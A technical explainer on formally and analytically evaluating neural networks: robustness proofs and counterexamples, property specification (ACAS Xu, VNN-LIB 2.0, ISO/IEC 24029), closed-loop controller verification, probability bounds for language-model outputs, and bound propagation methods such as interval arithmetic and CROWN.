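# Analytical evaluation of AI models: robustness bounds, structural soundness, output distributions and property verification

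## What analytical evaluation measures and the concepts it uses

Analytical evaluation means judging an AI model by mathematically analyzing the function it computes, its weights and architecture, or the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs. The more common practice is to run the model on a set of inputs and score the answers, which covers only those inputs. A trained neural network is a fixed mathematical function, so anyone who has its weights can also reason about inputs it has never been given. Much of the work so far concerns image classifiers and small networks for tasks such as aircraft collision avoidance. Work on large language models is newer, and the available guarantees are narrower.

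A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, and much of the field concerns whether a slight change to the input can change the classifier's answer. For example, if a classifier labels a photograph as a car, altering the brightness of some pixels by an amount no viewer would notice may change the label. Researchers have known for over a decade that this can happen. An evaluator who tests a classifier for this weakness can reach four quite different kinds of answer.

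| Answer | Logical claim | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| A test score: the label stayed correct on 970 of 1,000 altered photographs | Some inputs: these 1,000 and no others | The ability to run the model |
| A counterexample: one altered photograph that the model labels as a truck | One input: at least one failure exists | The ability to run the model; the weights make the search faster |
| A proof over a region: no alteration up to a stated size changes the label | Every input in the region, usually infinitely many | The weights and the architecture |
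| A bound on a probability: at most 0.1% of random alterations change the label | A share of inputs, or of outputs | Random queries for a statistical bound; weights or output probabilities for a computed one |

A single counterexample proves that a model can fail, but a long search that finds none is only weak evidence that it cannot. A bound on the probability of failure still allows some failures, and an attacker has no reason to choose alterations at random. Even if a model is guaranteed to handle 99.9% of random alterations correctly, an attacker may be able to find one of the remaining 0.1% every time.

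The methods an evaluator can use also depend on access to the model. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025), a monograph on proof methods, covers only white-box verifiers, which are programs that read the model's parameters. Outsiders who can only query a closed model must use black-box methods, which collect outputs for sampled inputs and give probabilistic guarantees.

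### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network takes a list of numbers, such as pixel brightnesses, and passes it through a sequence of layers. An affine layer multiplies the numbers by learned weights and adds learned constants ($Wx + b$). A non-linear function between affine layers acts on each number separately. The usual choice in this literature is ReLU, $\max(0, x)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A classifier's last layer produces one score per class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

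Once we fix which units in a ReLU network are positive and which are zero, the whole network is a linear function. But $k$ units can have up to $2^k$ such patterns.

Singh and colleagues work through a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and two classes:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2)$$
$$o_0 = h_1 + h_2 + 0.5, \qquad o_1 = 2h_1 - h_2 - 1$$

At the input (0.3, 0.4) the scores are 1.2 and 0.4, so the network picks class 0. Does it still pick class 0 nearby?

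Defining "nearby" requires a distance. The most common one here is the $L_\infty$ norm, the largest change in any single coordinate. The $L_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance. The perturbation region is the set of all points within a distance $\epsilon$ of the input, which for $L_\infty$ is a square or its higher-dimensional equivalent. A value of $\epsilon$ is close to meaningless without its norm, because the choice of norm greatly changes the claim. In an image of 784 pixels, for example, the corner of an $L_\infty$ region of size $\epsilon$ lies at an $L_2$ distance of $28\epsilon$ from the input. Neither norm captures a slight rotation well, since rotating a picture can change many pixels by a lot. For such cases evaluators define the region by the transformation itself, for example as all rotations within a few degrees or all deletions of a word from a text.

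The monograph proves that the network still predicts class 0 when each input moves by up to 0.3. The proof is short because the network is small. The gap between the scores is $o_0 - o_1 = 1.5 - h_1 + 2h_2$. Since $h_2$ is never negative and $h_1$ cannot exceed 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 in this region, the gap is always at least 0.2.

If we widen the region to 0.5, it contains the point (0.8, 0.9), where the scores are 2.2 and 2.4, so the network picks class 1. This point is a counterexample, so the property is false at this size. The points where class 1 wins fill about 1.8% of the wider square, so a uniformly random perturbation keeps the original class with a probability of about 98.2%. This probability is the network's probabilistic robustness at that input. A tester who tries 20 random points from the wider square has roughly a 69% chance of seeing no failures, even though a counterexample exists.

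The robustness radius is the largest distance the input can move in any direction without changing the decision. In this example it is 0.4, because the gap is at least $0.8 - 2\epsilon$, which reaches zero at $\epsilon = 0.4$. The radius of a realistic network cannot be calculated this directly, but it can be bounded. A proof that the decision holds up to a distance of 0.3 gives a lower bound on the radius, called a robustness bound, and a counterexample at 0.5 gives an upper bound. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) groups the methods in a similar way, with formal verification for lower bounds on adversarial robustness, adversarial testing for upper bounds, and statistical verification for probabilistic robustness.

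A radius applies to only one input, so to grade a whole model, evaluators usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that a verifier has proven robust at a stated radius. Correctness is required because, as Singh and colleagues point out, a classifier that always predicts the same class is perfectly robust but useless. Each proof covers the surroundings of one test input, but certified accuracy is still partly a test score because it is an average over a sample of inputs.

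### Properties and verifiers

Robustness is one example of a property. A property has two parts, a precondition $\varphi$ that defines a set of inputs and a postcondition $\psi$ that defines the acceptable outputs. The network $f$ satisfies the property when every input in $\varphi$ gives an output in $\psi$, or $f(\varphi) \subseteq \psi$. A local property concerns the region around one input, like the square around (0.3, 0.4). A global property concerns a region defined without reference to any test input.

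A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and returns one of three results: proven, disproven (with a counterexample) or unknown. It is sound if it never declares a false property proven. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property it accepts. Even a program that always returns "unknown" is sound, so a good verifier must also prove or disprove properties often and quickly.

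The example network shows how a sound verifier can fail to prove a true property. The simplest method computes a separate range for each number in the network. When the inputs can move by 0.3, it finds that $o_0$ lies between 0.6 and 2.3 and $o_1$ between −1.3 and 1.6. Both ranges are correct, but they overlap, so the method cannot rule out that $o_1$ exceeds $o_0$ for some allowed input, even though it never does. The ranges ignore the fact that both scores depend on the same $h_1$ and $h_2$. If the inputs can move by only 0.1, the ranges no longer overlap and the same method proves the property.

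Complete verifiers are not always practical, because deciding robustness for feedforward ReLU networks is NP-complete and every known method can take time exponential in the size of the network in the worst case. For arbitrary architectures and properties, the problem is undecidable. In practice, people run complete verifiers with a time limit, and a verifier that reaches it returns "unknown", as an incomplete verifier can.

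### When the output is a probability distribution

A language model does not fit this picture directly. Given a prompt, it returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software around it picks a token, appends it and runs the model again until an end marker comes up. The probability of a complete response $s$ to a prompt $p$ is therefore a product:

$$\mu_p(s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_M(t_i \mid p,\, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

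These probabilities, taken over all possible responses, are the model's output distribution. A claim like "the model never leaks an email address" is unlikely to be provable, because most responses have at least a tiny probability. It makes more sense to ask about the total probability of the responses that leak one.

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, make this precise with an oracle, a fixed procedure $\Phi$ that reads a complete response and decides whether it satisfies the property. The quantity of interest is the total probability of the responses that pass:

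$$P = \sum_{s \,:\, \Phi(s)\ \text{true}} \mu_p(s)$$

The number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length, so in general nobody can compute $P$ exactly. Sampling some responses and counting gives an estimate, but it works poorly for rare behaviors, which safety questions tend to concern. If a model leaks private data in one response out of 10,000, then 100 samples have about a 1% chance of including a leak. Wadhwa and colleagues compute guaranteed lower and upper limits on $P$ by working through the likely responses systematically, and they report results on open-weight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. Their method needs the next-token probabilities, which a chat window does not display. It also uses the model's raw probabilities, which correspond to sampling at temperature 1, and $P$ is different for a service that samples at another temperature.

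Two papers differ on whether verifying modern language models is practical because they address different claims. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation*, call formal verification computationally infeasible for these models because its running time is exponential and it needs white-box access. They want to know how a model behaves across many altered versions of an input, and they settle for statistical bounds from black-box queries. Wadhwa and colleagues describe sound verification as practical, but the *BEAVER* limits, which hold with certainty, apply to a share of the responses to one fixed prompt. When a probability is quoted for a language model, it therefore helps to know what it ranges over (altered inputs, responses or prompts) and whether the bound is certain or holds only with some stated confidence.

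A property can also involve several predictions. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) describes a system that takes a logical formula over a set of token predictions and uses the model's probabilities for each prediction to compute the probability that the formula holds. The score measures how strongly those probabilities support a constraint, rather than the number of correct answers, as a benchmark would.

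### Where this sits among evaluation practices

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, 2021) divides assessment methods into statistical, formal and empirical ones. Statistical methods measure performance on a dataset and compare it with a threshold. Formal methods prove a mathematical property over a domain. Empirical methods rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement, and include field trials. The distinction between statistical and empirical methods is based on reproducibility, since expert judgement may vary when an assessment is repeated. Most machine-learning researchers would call both of them empirical testing, and "empirical" has that broader sense below.

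According to the report, tests are unlikely to cover enough input variation to guarantee anything, and validation usually has to approximate because networks have so many inputs and parameters. The report recommends combining methods, each of which gives a partial indicator. Part 2 of the series, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), covers the use of formal methods.

The standards also define robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances", which is far broader than anything a verifier can check. A robustness proof establishes something closer to what the draft of part 3, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 (2025), calls stability, which means that the output doesn't change under specified perturbations of the input. A proof of stability under small pixel changes doesn't show how the model will perform in fog or with a broken camera.

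Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025), in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, take a wider view. They annotated more than 125 papers on AI evaluation and found six paradigms, with a few papers belonging to more than one:

| Paradigm | What it does | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Compares systems on standard test sets | 72 (57%) |
| Exploratory | Tests a hypothesis about how a system behaves | 18 (14%) |
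| Construct-oriented | Infers underlying abilities from responses | 15 (12%) |
| Evals | Looks for unsafe behaviour, often by adversarial probing | 13 (10%) |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) | Seeks bounds or guarantees on behaviour | 10 (7.9%) |
| Real-world impact | Measures effects on people using the system | 4 (3.2%) |

The sample was chosen for variety, so the percentages are at best a rough guide to the field. Robustness proofs fit best under TEVV. Burden and colleagues say this paradigm offers formal guarantees but requires a deep understanding of the system, which evaluators of general-purpose models often lack. They found it mostly in reinforcement learning and applied fields such as autonomous driving.

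However, analytical evaluation only partly fits within TEVV. The survey defines evaluation as the measurement of behaviour, so it excludes mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings. Any judgement based on a model's weights is either a borderline case under that definition or falls outside it.

### Structural soundness

Structural soundness here means the extent to which a model's weights, architecture and internal computation support the behaviour that someone claims for it. The term appears to have no settled technical definition for AI models. The glossary in ISO/IEC's technical report defines robustness, testing, validation and verification, but not structural soundness. The closest established term is probably "conceptual soundness", which bank supervisors use to describe whether a model's design and assumptions suit its purpose.

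Clemens (2021), in *MLDS*, argued for inspecting weights directly because indirect measures such as loss, the error that training minimises, can miss hidden bad behaviour, including behaviour planted on purpose. He released a dataset of thousands of trained networks and showed that networks with identical training data cluster together in weight space, while even a small change to the data makes them diverge. This is good evidence that weights carry information about training, but much weaker evidence that an evaluator can use them to tell good behaviour from bad.

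Structural soundness is easy to confuse with the soundness of a verifier, but one can hold without the other. Singh and colleagues describe a method for finding which parts of a network's internal computation a robustness proof depends on. For networks with standard training, the proofs were valid but relied on spurious input features that made no sense to a human. For networks whose training included the verifier, the proofs did not rely on spurious features, but they also missed some meaningful ones.

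## Writing a property that can be checked

A verifier needs a formula, but most people start with an informal requirement, such as "small changes shouldn't fool the classifier" or "the autopilot should never ignore an aircraft that is about to hit it". To turn the requirement into a formula, someone has to decide which inputs count, how far they can vary and which outputs are acceptable. The proof applies only to that formula, so if the formula is badly chosen, a correct proof may not show that the model meets the original requirement.

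### Properties of a single run

Vehicle's *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for a specification language, builds up local robustness for a network that reads handwritten digits. Besides the usual $L_\infty$ limit on the perturbation $p$, it requires the altered image to be valid, which means that each of its 28 × 28 pixels lies between 0 and 1. For an image $x_0$ whose correct digit is $y$, the property is then

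$$\forall p:\ \lVert p \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon \ \text{ and }\ x_0 - p \in [0,1]^{784}\ \Rightarrow\ f_y(x_0 - p) > f_j(x_0 - p)\ \text{ for every } j \ne y$$

The validity condition is easy to forget, but without it a verifier could return a counterexample with pixel values outside the valid range. The choice of $y$ also matters. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) require only that the perturbed input get the same label as the original, so a network that misclassifies an image can still count as robust on that image. It would fail under the tutorial's formula even with no perturbation ($p = 0$).

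An output-range property, often called a reachability property, puts limits on the numbers a network can produce. The two-input example network from the previous section satisfies this one:

$$\forall x \in [0,1]^2:\ 0.5 \le o_0(x) \le 2.5$$

In that square $o_0$ equals $0.5 + \max(x_1 + x_2,\ 2x_1)$, which gives both limits.

An "if-then" safety rule ties a condition that means something to the user to an output that the user would accept. In the same network, suppose that $x_2$ is a sensor reading and that the network should always pick class 0 when the reading is zero or negative:

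$$\forall x:\ x_2 \le 0\ \Rightarrow\ o_0(x) > o_1(x)$$

This holds for every such input, however large. When $x_2$ is non-positive, $h_2$ is at least as large as $h_1$, so the gap between the scores, $1.5 - h_1 + 2h_2$, is at least 1.5.

The digit property is local and the other two are global. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), standard 24029-2 on formal methods, notes that evaluators verify local properties more often because they are easier to specify. Writing a global property means describing the relevant inputs without pointing to an example. This is easy when the inputs are speeds and distances, as in air traffic collision avoidance, the example the standard gives, but nobody knows how to express "every image that contains a stop sign" as a condition on pixels.

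### Properties that compare two runs

Some wishes concern how two outputs relate to each other, so their formulas contain two inputs. These are relational properties. Monotonicity, for example, means that raising one input never lowers the output:

$$\forall x, x':\ x_1 \le x'_1 \ \text{ and }\ x_2 = x'_2\ \Rightarrow\ o(x) \le o(x')$$

In the example network, $o_0$ has this property but $o_1$ doesn't. The inputs (0, −0.5) and (0.3, −0.5) are a counterexample, because $o_1$ falls from −1.5 at the first to −1.8 at the second.

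Individual fairness has a similar form. In its simplest version, two people who differ only in a protected attribute $a$, such as sex, must get the same decision:

$$\forall x, x':\ x_i = x'_i \ \text{ for every } i \ne a\ \Rightarrow\ \arg\max_j f_j(x) = \arg\max_j f_j(x')$$

If $x_2$ were the protected attribute in the example network, the inputs (0.8, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.1) would break the rule, since the first gets class 1 and the second gets class 0. A network that satisfies the formula can still discriminate through a proxy, such as a postcode, because the formula holds the postcode fixed.

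Fukuda and colleagues study global robustness, which they define over a whole box of inputs $\Omega$ for one output $\ell$:

$$\forall x, x' \in \Omega:\ \lVert x - x' \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon\ \Rightarrow\ \lvert f_\ell(x) - f_\ell(x') \rvert \le \delta$$

In adaptive cruise control, for example, similar traffic situations should not lead to drastically different control actions. The formula limits how much a number can change. A formula that required an unchanged label instead would be false for every useful classifier, because if a classifier uses two classes anywhere in the box, some pair of neighbouring inputs lies on either side of the boundary between them.

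Relational properties are harder to prove. Most existing methods run two copies of the network side by side, and Fukuda and colleagues also bound the difference between the copies at each neuron. Bounding each copy separately would lose the information that the two inputs are close together.

### ACAS Xu, the standard test case

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and its neural-network version has been the field's main test case since 2017. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the benchmark as 45 ReLU networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers, and ten properties. Each network has five inputs:

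- the distance $\rho$ to the other aircraft (the intruder)
- the angle $\theta$ at which the intruder appears
- the intruder's heading $\psi$ relative to the own aircraft
- the speeds of the two aircraft, $v_{own}$ and $v_{int}$

The five outputs are scores for the advisories "clear of conflict" (COC), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The designers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost.

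The third property says in words that if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the own aircraft, the system must not report "clear of conflict". With the bounds that Katz and colleagues set in their 2017 paper on the verifier Reluplex, in feet, radians and feet per second, it reads:

$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad -0.06 \le \theta \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10,\quad v_{own} \ge 980,\quad v_{int} \ge 960$$
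$$\Rightarrow\quad \min(o_{WL},\, o_{WR},\, o_{SL},\, o_{SR}) < o_{COC}$$

In the formal property, "straight ahead" means within about 3.4 degrees to either side, and "towards" means a heading close to $\pi$, the opposite direction. These choices are reasonable, but they make the property much narrower than its description. The aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so the property covers only the last second or so before their paths meet. A network could satisfy it and still output "clear of conflict" for a head-on intruder 5,000 feet away. It could also satisfy the property by advising any turn, including one in the wrong direction.

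Verifiers negate the formula and search for an input inside the bounds at which $o_{COC}$ is less than or equal to all four other scores. If no such input exists, the property is proven.

The competition checks the first four properties on all 45 networks and each of the other six on a single network, for a total of 186 instances. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Current verifiers, most of which split each problem into cases, have a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

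### Remaining useful life of aircraft components

Collins Aerospace contributed a benchmark in which three convolutional networks estimate how long a mechanical component will last. Each reads a time window of sensor measurements, 400 to 800 numbers in all. The benchmark's properties cover three of the types above:

| Type | Requirement | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness (local) | The estimate stays stable when some measurements change | Changes of 5% to 40% in 2 to 16 measurements |
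| Monotonicity (local) | The estimate moves in the right direction when measurements shift | Shifts of 5% to 20% from a given point |
| If-then | The estimate falls within an expected range | Given input ranges, of varying width |

The robustness changes are large, but they affect at most 16 of 400 measurements (4%). This fits a few faulty sensor readings much better than it fits noise on every channel.

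Since the monotonicity property is local, the output at the reference point is a known number, so the property needs only one run of the network, unlike the general version. A script generates the robustness and monotonicity properties around random test points. But the if-then properties need someone who knows what lifetime to expect under given conditions, which is probably a large part of why most benchmarks consist of local robustness properties.

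### A common language for properties

Most verifiers read properties in a format called VNN-LIB. In version 1.0, a file contains constraints on variables named X for the network's inputs and Y for its outputs, and the network itself sits in a separate file in the ONNX format. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, list four defects of that version:

- It had no formal syntax, so verifiers accepted incompatible variants.
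- It assumed one network with one input and one output.
- Authors could not state whether they meant real numbers or the rounded floating-point numbers that computers use.
- It had no formal semantics, so nobody could prove that a verifier was solving the problem in the file.

Benchmark designers got around these limits by changing the network. Ladner and colleagues describe an aircraft taxiing benchmark whose property relates the output to the input. The format could not express this, so the designers added a connection that copies the inputs into the outputs. For a power-grid benchmark, the designers built the sines and cosines of the physical constraints into the network because the format had no trigonometric functions. For relational properties, people merged two copies of a network into one file. Roy and colleagues object that the verified file then differs from the deployed one, and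 that verifiers cannot share bounds between the copies.

Version 2.0 allows several networks in one query, several inputs and outputs for each, and constraints on hidden layers. An author can also declare that two networks are the same, or that they have the same structure with different weights, as happens after retraining. Apart from a line with the version number, the query below is enough to look for a violation of monotonicity in $o_1$:

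```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input  V real [2])
  (declare-output W real [2]))
(assert (<= X[0] V[0]))
(assert (== X[1] V[1]))
(assert (> Y[1] W[1]))
```

Indices start at zero, so `Y[1]` is $o_1$. The pair of points found earlier satisfies all three assertions, so a verifier should return a counterexample.

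The type `real` explicitly permits the verifier to treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although the deployed network will round its results. Many verifiers already did this silently. Roy and colleagues kept such verifiers within the standard, as long as whoever writes the query authorises the approximation. Version 2.0 still has only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so the power-grid benchmark would have to keep its sines and cosines inside the network.

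Adoption has been fast. In the 2026 competition, all 24 benchmarks in the regular track came with a version 2.0 specification, and four in the extended track existed only in that version, including one on the monotonicity of ACAS Xu networks. Verifier support is still incomplete, however. Ladner and colleagues report that tools fell back to version 1.0 files when they encountered unsupported constructs, and according to Vehicle's tutorial, the verifier Marabou accepts only one occurrence of a network per specification.

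### The criteria in ISO/IEC 24029-2

VNN-LIB fixes how to write a property down, whereas the ISO/IEC standard is about which properties to write. It covers four kinds and pairs each with a criterion, meaning a rule for judging the result:

| Property | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Stability | How far the output stays the same when the inputs change |
| Sensitivity | How far the output varies when the inputs change |
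| Relevance | How each input ranks in its effect on the output, compared with the others |
| Reachability | Whether an AI agent can reach a given set of states in a given environment |

Stability and sensitivity measure opposite things, and a good network needs both, since it should ignore noise and respond to information. (A note in the published standard says that a more sensitive network is *less* likely to change its output when the change is informative. This looks like an editing slip, because the 2022 draft has it the other way round.)

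An evaluator can pose stability as a yes-or-no question, such as whether the variation stays under a threshold, or as an open one, such as what the size of the largest stable domain is. The second amounts to asking for the robustness radius. ISO/IEC advises against stability properties for chaotic systems, where tiny changes in the input change the correct output.

All of this depends on what the standard calls the domain, the set of inputs for which the network is meant to work. The author has to describe the domain with clearly defined attributes, which should have bounds. For a face recognition system, the bounds might be a minimum face size of 40 × 40 pixels and at least 70% of the face visible. Visibility would be hard to turn into a formula that a verifier accepts.

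### When a network steers a physical system

The ACAS Xu property above concerns one advisory at one moment. A pilot follows the advisory, the aircraft moves, and the network gets new inputs that depend on its earlier output. Safety requires that this closed loop never reach a collision state. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) explains that claims about behaviour over time need a model of the system's dynamics as well as the network.

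The usual method starts with a set of initial states. The tool bounds the network's outputs over that set, uses the equations of motion to compute a set that contains every possible next state, then repeats both steps from that new set. If none of these sets touches the unsafe region, the tool has proven the property up to the chosen time horizon. The proof depends on the equations of motion. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), which studies simplified collision avoidance networks, concludes that the real system is safe if it obeys the assumed dynamics.

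Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four tools did on 12 closed-loop benchmarks. One of these is VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that issues climb and descent advisories every second. The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the own aircraft, which is descending towards it. If $h(k)$ is the difference in altitude after $k$ seconds, the property is

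$$\lvert h(k) \rvert > 100 \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, 10$$

for every starting state and every acceleration that the pilot may choose in response to the advisories. Some tools could not handle the pilot's free choice, so the organisers let them fix a strategy instead. CORA and CROWN-Reach ran both strategies and agreed on every verdict:

| Initial descent (feet per second) | Pilot always takes the middle acceleration | Pilot always takes the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer | Closest approach under the hardest permitted climb |
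|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proven | Proven | 111 feet |
| 22.5 | Proven | Disproven | 105 feet |
| 25.5 | Disproven | Disproven | 99 feet |
| 28.5 | Disproven | Disproven | 92 feet |

The last column is calculated from the benchmark's equations of motion, assuming the intruder starts 129 feet below and the pilot climbs as hard as the rules permit from the first second. In the bottom two rows, even this climb breaks the 100-foot limit. No advisory could have prevented that, so these two counterexamples result from the starting position and aren't evidence of a faulty network. The row for 22.5 is more informative because its verdict depends on what the pilot does. Even the two proofs for 19.5 don't quite establish the original property, which lets the pilot switch between accelerations in any order.

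CORA's results cover 23 instances of the 12 benchmarks. Between them, the tools proved 14 of these instances, disproved seven and left two open. In one of the open instances, a cart must balance a pole. The network acts every 0.02 seconds, so it makes 500 decisions in the ten seconds that the property covers. Small overestimates build up at each step, and CORA succeeded only after the initial set was shrunk to 40% of its width in each dimension. In the other, a spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that depends on its distance from the docking target. Simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's computed sets grew until they were useless. The initial set includes a speed of 0.396 where the limit is 0.403, which may be part of the difficulty.

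The verdicts were essentially the same as in 2025. The controllers are also small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

For a single pendulum, immrax disproved a property that the other three tools proved, and the disagreement came from different interpretations of that property. In the benchmarks, a network samples the state at fixed intervals and holds its output in between, but immrax models the network as reacting continuously. Both verdicts can be right because they concern different systems. Closed-loop specifications have no counterpart to VNN-LIB, and the organisers still distribute them as plain text. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that a standard format would help.

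### Why text is harder

A property about pixels or speeds can use the distance between numbers, but sentences have no such natural distance. Adding "not" is a small edit that reverses a sentence's meaning, while a good paraphrase may share no words with the original.

An evaluator can instead list the permitted edits, such as replacing a word with a synonym, so that every counterexample is a real text. But a 20-word sentence with five synonyms for each word has about 3.7 quadrillion versions, and the list still omits most paraphrases.

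The safeNLP benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues include in the competition, moves the problem into an embedding space. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a sentence, and sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The benchmark uses two datasets, one of people asking a chatbot whether it is human and one of medical questions. Its authors built each property in several steps:

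1. They took a sentence from the positive class, such as a user asking "are you a robot?".
2. They generated variants with the same meaning by changing characters and words, and by having the language model Vicuna rephrase the sentence.
3. They computed an embedding for each variant with a model called Sentence-BERT.
4. They drew the smallest box around these points in a 30-dimensional space.

The property requires a small classifier, with 128 hidden units, to assign every point $z$ in the box to the positive class:

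$$\forall z \in [l_1, u_1] \times \dots \times [l_{30}, u_{30}]:\ f_{pos}(z) > f_{neg}(z)$$

This is the same kind of formula as for images, and verifiers can handle it, but the box fits the language poorly. A box in 30 dimensions has over a billion corners, and the variants of one sentence occupy only a handful of points inside it. The other points may not be embeddings of real sentences, so a counterexample may be a list of numbers that no user could produce. A paraphrase that the generator didn't produce may also fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. Enlarging the box catches more paraphrases, but it also takes in more empty space and perhaps some sentences that belong in the negative class, for which the property would then require the wrong answer.

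The proof also doesn't cover Sentence-BERT, which computes the embeddings. If Sentence-BERT gives a rephrased question an unusual embedding that falls outside the boxes, the classifier can misclassify the question even though it is fully verified inside them. The benchmark paper proposes using verified classifiers to filter the inputs to larger language systems. The proof would then cover only the filter's decisions inside the boxes, and the larger system would remain unverified.

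## Computing guaranteed output bounds layer by layer

To prove a property, a verifier has to account for every output that the permitted inputs can produce. Bound propagation does this by computing guaranteed limits on the values in each layer in turn. The method is fast, and such methods scale to networks with millions of neurons or more than 100 layers, according to the monograph by Singh and colleagues. However, the limits are usually wider than the true range.

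A network with two ReLU units is enough to show how the methods differ:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2), \qquad z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2$$

Both inputs range over [−1, 1]. If both units are positive, $y$ equals $2x_1$, and if only one is positive, $y$ equals $z_1$ or $z_2$. None of these can exceed 2, and $y$ reaches 2 at (1, 1), so the true maximum is 2.

### Interval propagation

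Interval propagation is the method from the opening section that keeps a separate range for each number. For an affine layer, it is convenient to describe each range by its centre $\mu$ and its radius $r$. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule as

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The absolute values are there because every input may sit at whichever end of its range pushes the output furthest. ReLU never decreases, so the method applies it to both ends, and a range $[l, u]$ becomes $[\max(0, l), \max(0, u)]$.

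In the example, both inputs have centre 0 and radius 1, so $z_1$ and $z_2$ have centre 0 and radius 2. After ReLU, each unit's output lies between 0 and 2, so their sum lies between 0 and 4.

The bound of 4 is correct, but it is twice the true maximum. The unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)$ reaches 2 only when $x_2 = 1$, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$ reaches 2 only when $x_2 = -1$. The two ranges contain no information about $x_2$, so adding them combines two cases that can't occur together.

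### Linear relaxation

A tighter method bounds each neuron by linear functions instead of fixed numbers. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced a version called CROWN, and *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly. The two are close enough that *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) treats them as the same analysis.

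Suppose a verifier already knows that the input $z$ of a ReLU lies between $l$ and $u$. If $l \ge 0$, the output is exactly $z$. If $u \le 0$, it is exactly 0. Only when $l < 0 < u$ is the sign undecided, and the literature calls such a neuron unstable. The verifier then encloses the ReLU between two lines:

$$\alpha z \ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

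The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 keeps it below the graph.

In the example, $l = -2$ and $u = 2$ for both units, so the upper line is $0.5z + 1$. Adding the two lines gives

$$y \le 0.5(x_1 + x_2) + 1 + 0.5(x_1 - x_2) + 1 = x_1 + 2 \le 3$$

The bound improves from 4 to 3 because the lines preserve one unit's tendency to rise with $x_2$ and the other's tendency to fall, so $x_2$ cancels. Some error remains because the lines lie above the ReLUs. At the input (1, 0), for example, each line has the value 1.5, while each unit outputs 1.

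In a deeper network, the verifier starts at the output and works backwards. It writes the output as a linear function of the last hidden layer, then replaces each ReLU with a line. For an upper bound, it uses the upper line where the ReLU's coefficient is positive and the lower line where it is negative. Affine layers need no approximation, since substituting one linear function into another gives a linear function. At the input layer, the verifier has a bound of the form $f(x) \le a \cdot x + c$ that holds over the whole perturbation region. For an $L_\infty$ region of size $\epsilon$ around $x_0$, the largest value of the right-hand side is

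$$a \cdot x_0 + c + \epsilon\,\lVert a \rVert_1$$

where $\lVert a \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute coefficients. The example has $a = (1, 0)$, $c = 2$, $x_0 = (0, 0)$ and $\epsilon = 1$, which gives 3 again.

The verifier needs $l$ and $u$ for a neuron before it can draw the lines, so it has to repeat the backward pass for each hidden layer. This makes the amount of computation quadratic in the number of layers. To save time, LeCates and Wu's tool first runs interval propagation to find the stable neurons, which need no approximation, and then runs the slower backward passes on the unstable ones.

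Zhang and colleagues reported that CROWN could bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single processor core. Its robustness bounds were up to 26% larger than those of Fast-Lin, an earlier method that required the upper and lower lines to be parallel. CROWN also handles smooth functions such as sigmoid and tanh by bounding them with tangents and chords.

### From an output bound to a robustness bound

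To prove robustness, a verifier bounds the margins between the correct class $y$ and each rival:

$$m_j(x) = f_y(x) - f_j(x) \quad \text{for every } j \ne y$$

If the lower bound on every margin is positive, no input in the region changes the label. With ten classes there are nine margins, so it is enough to check that the smallest of the nine lower bounds is positive.

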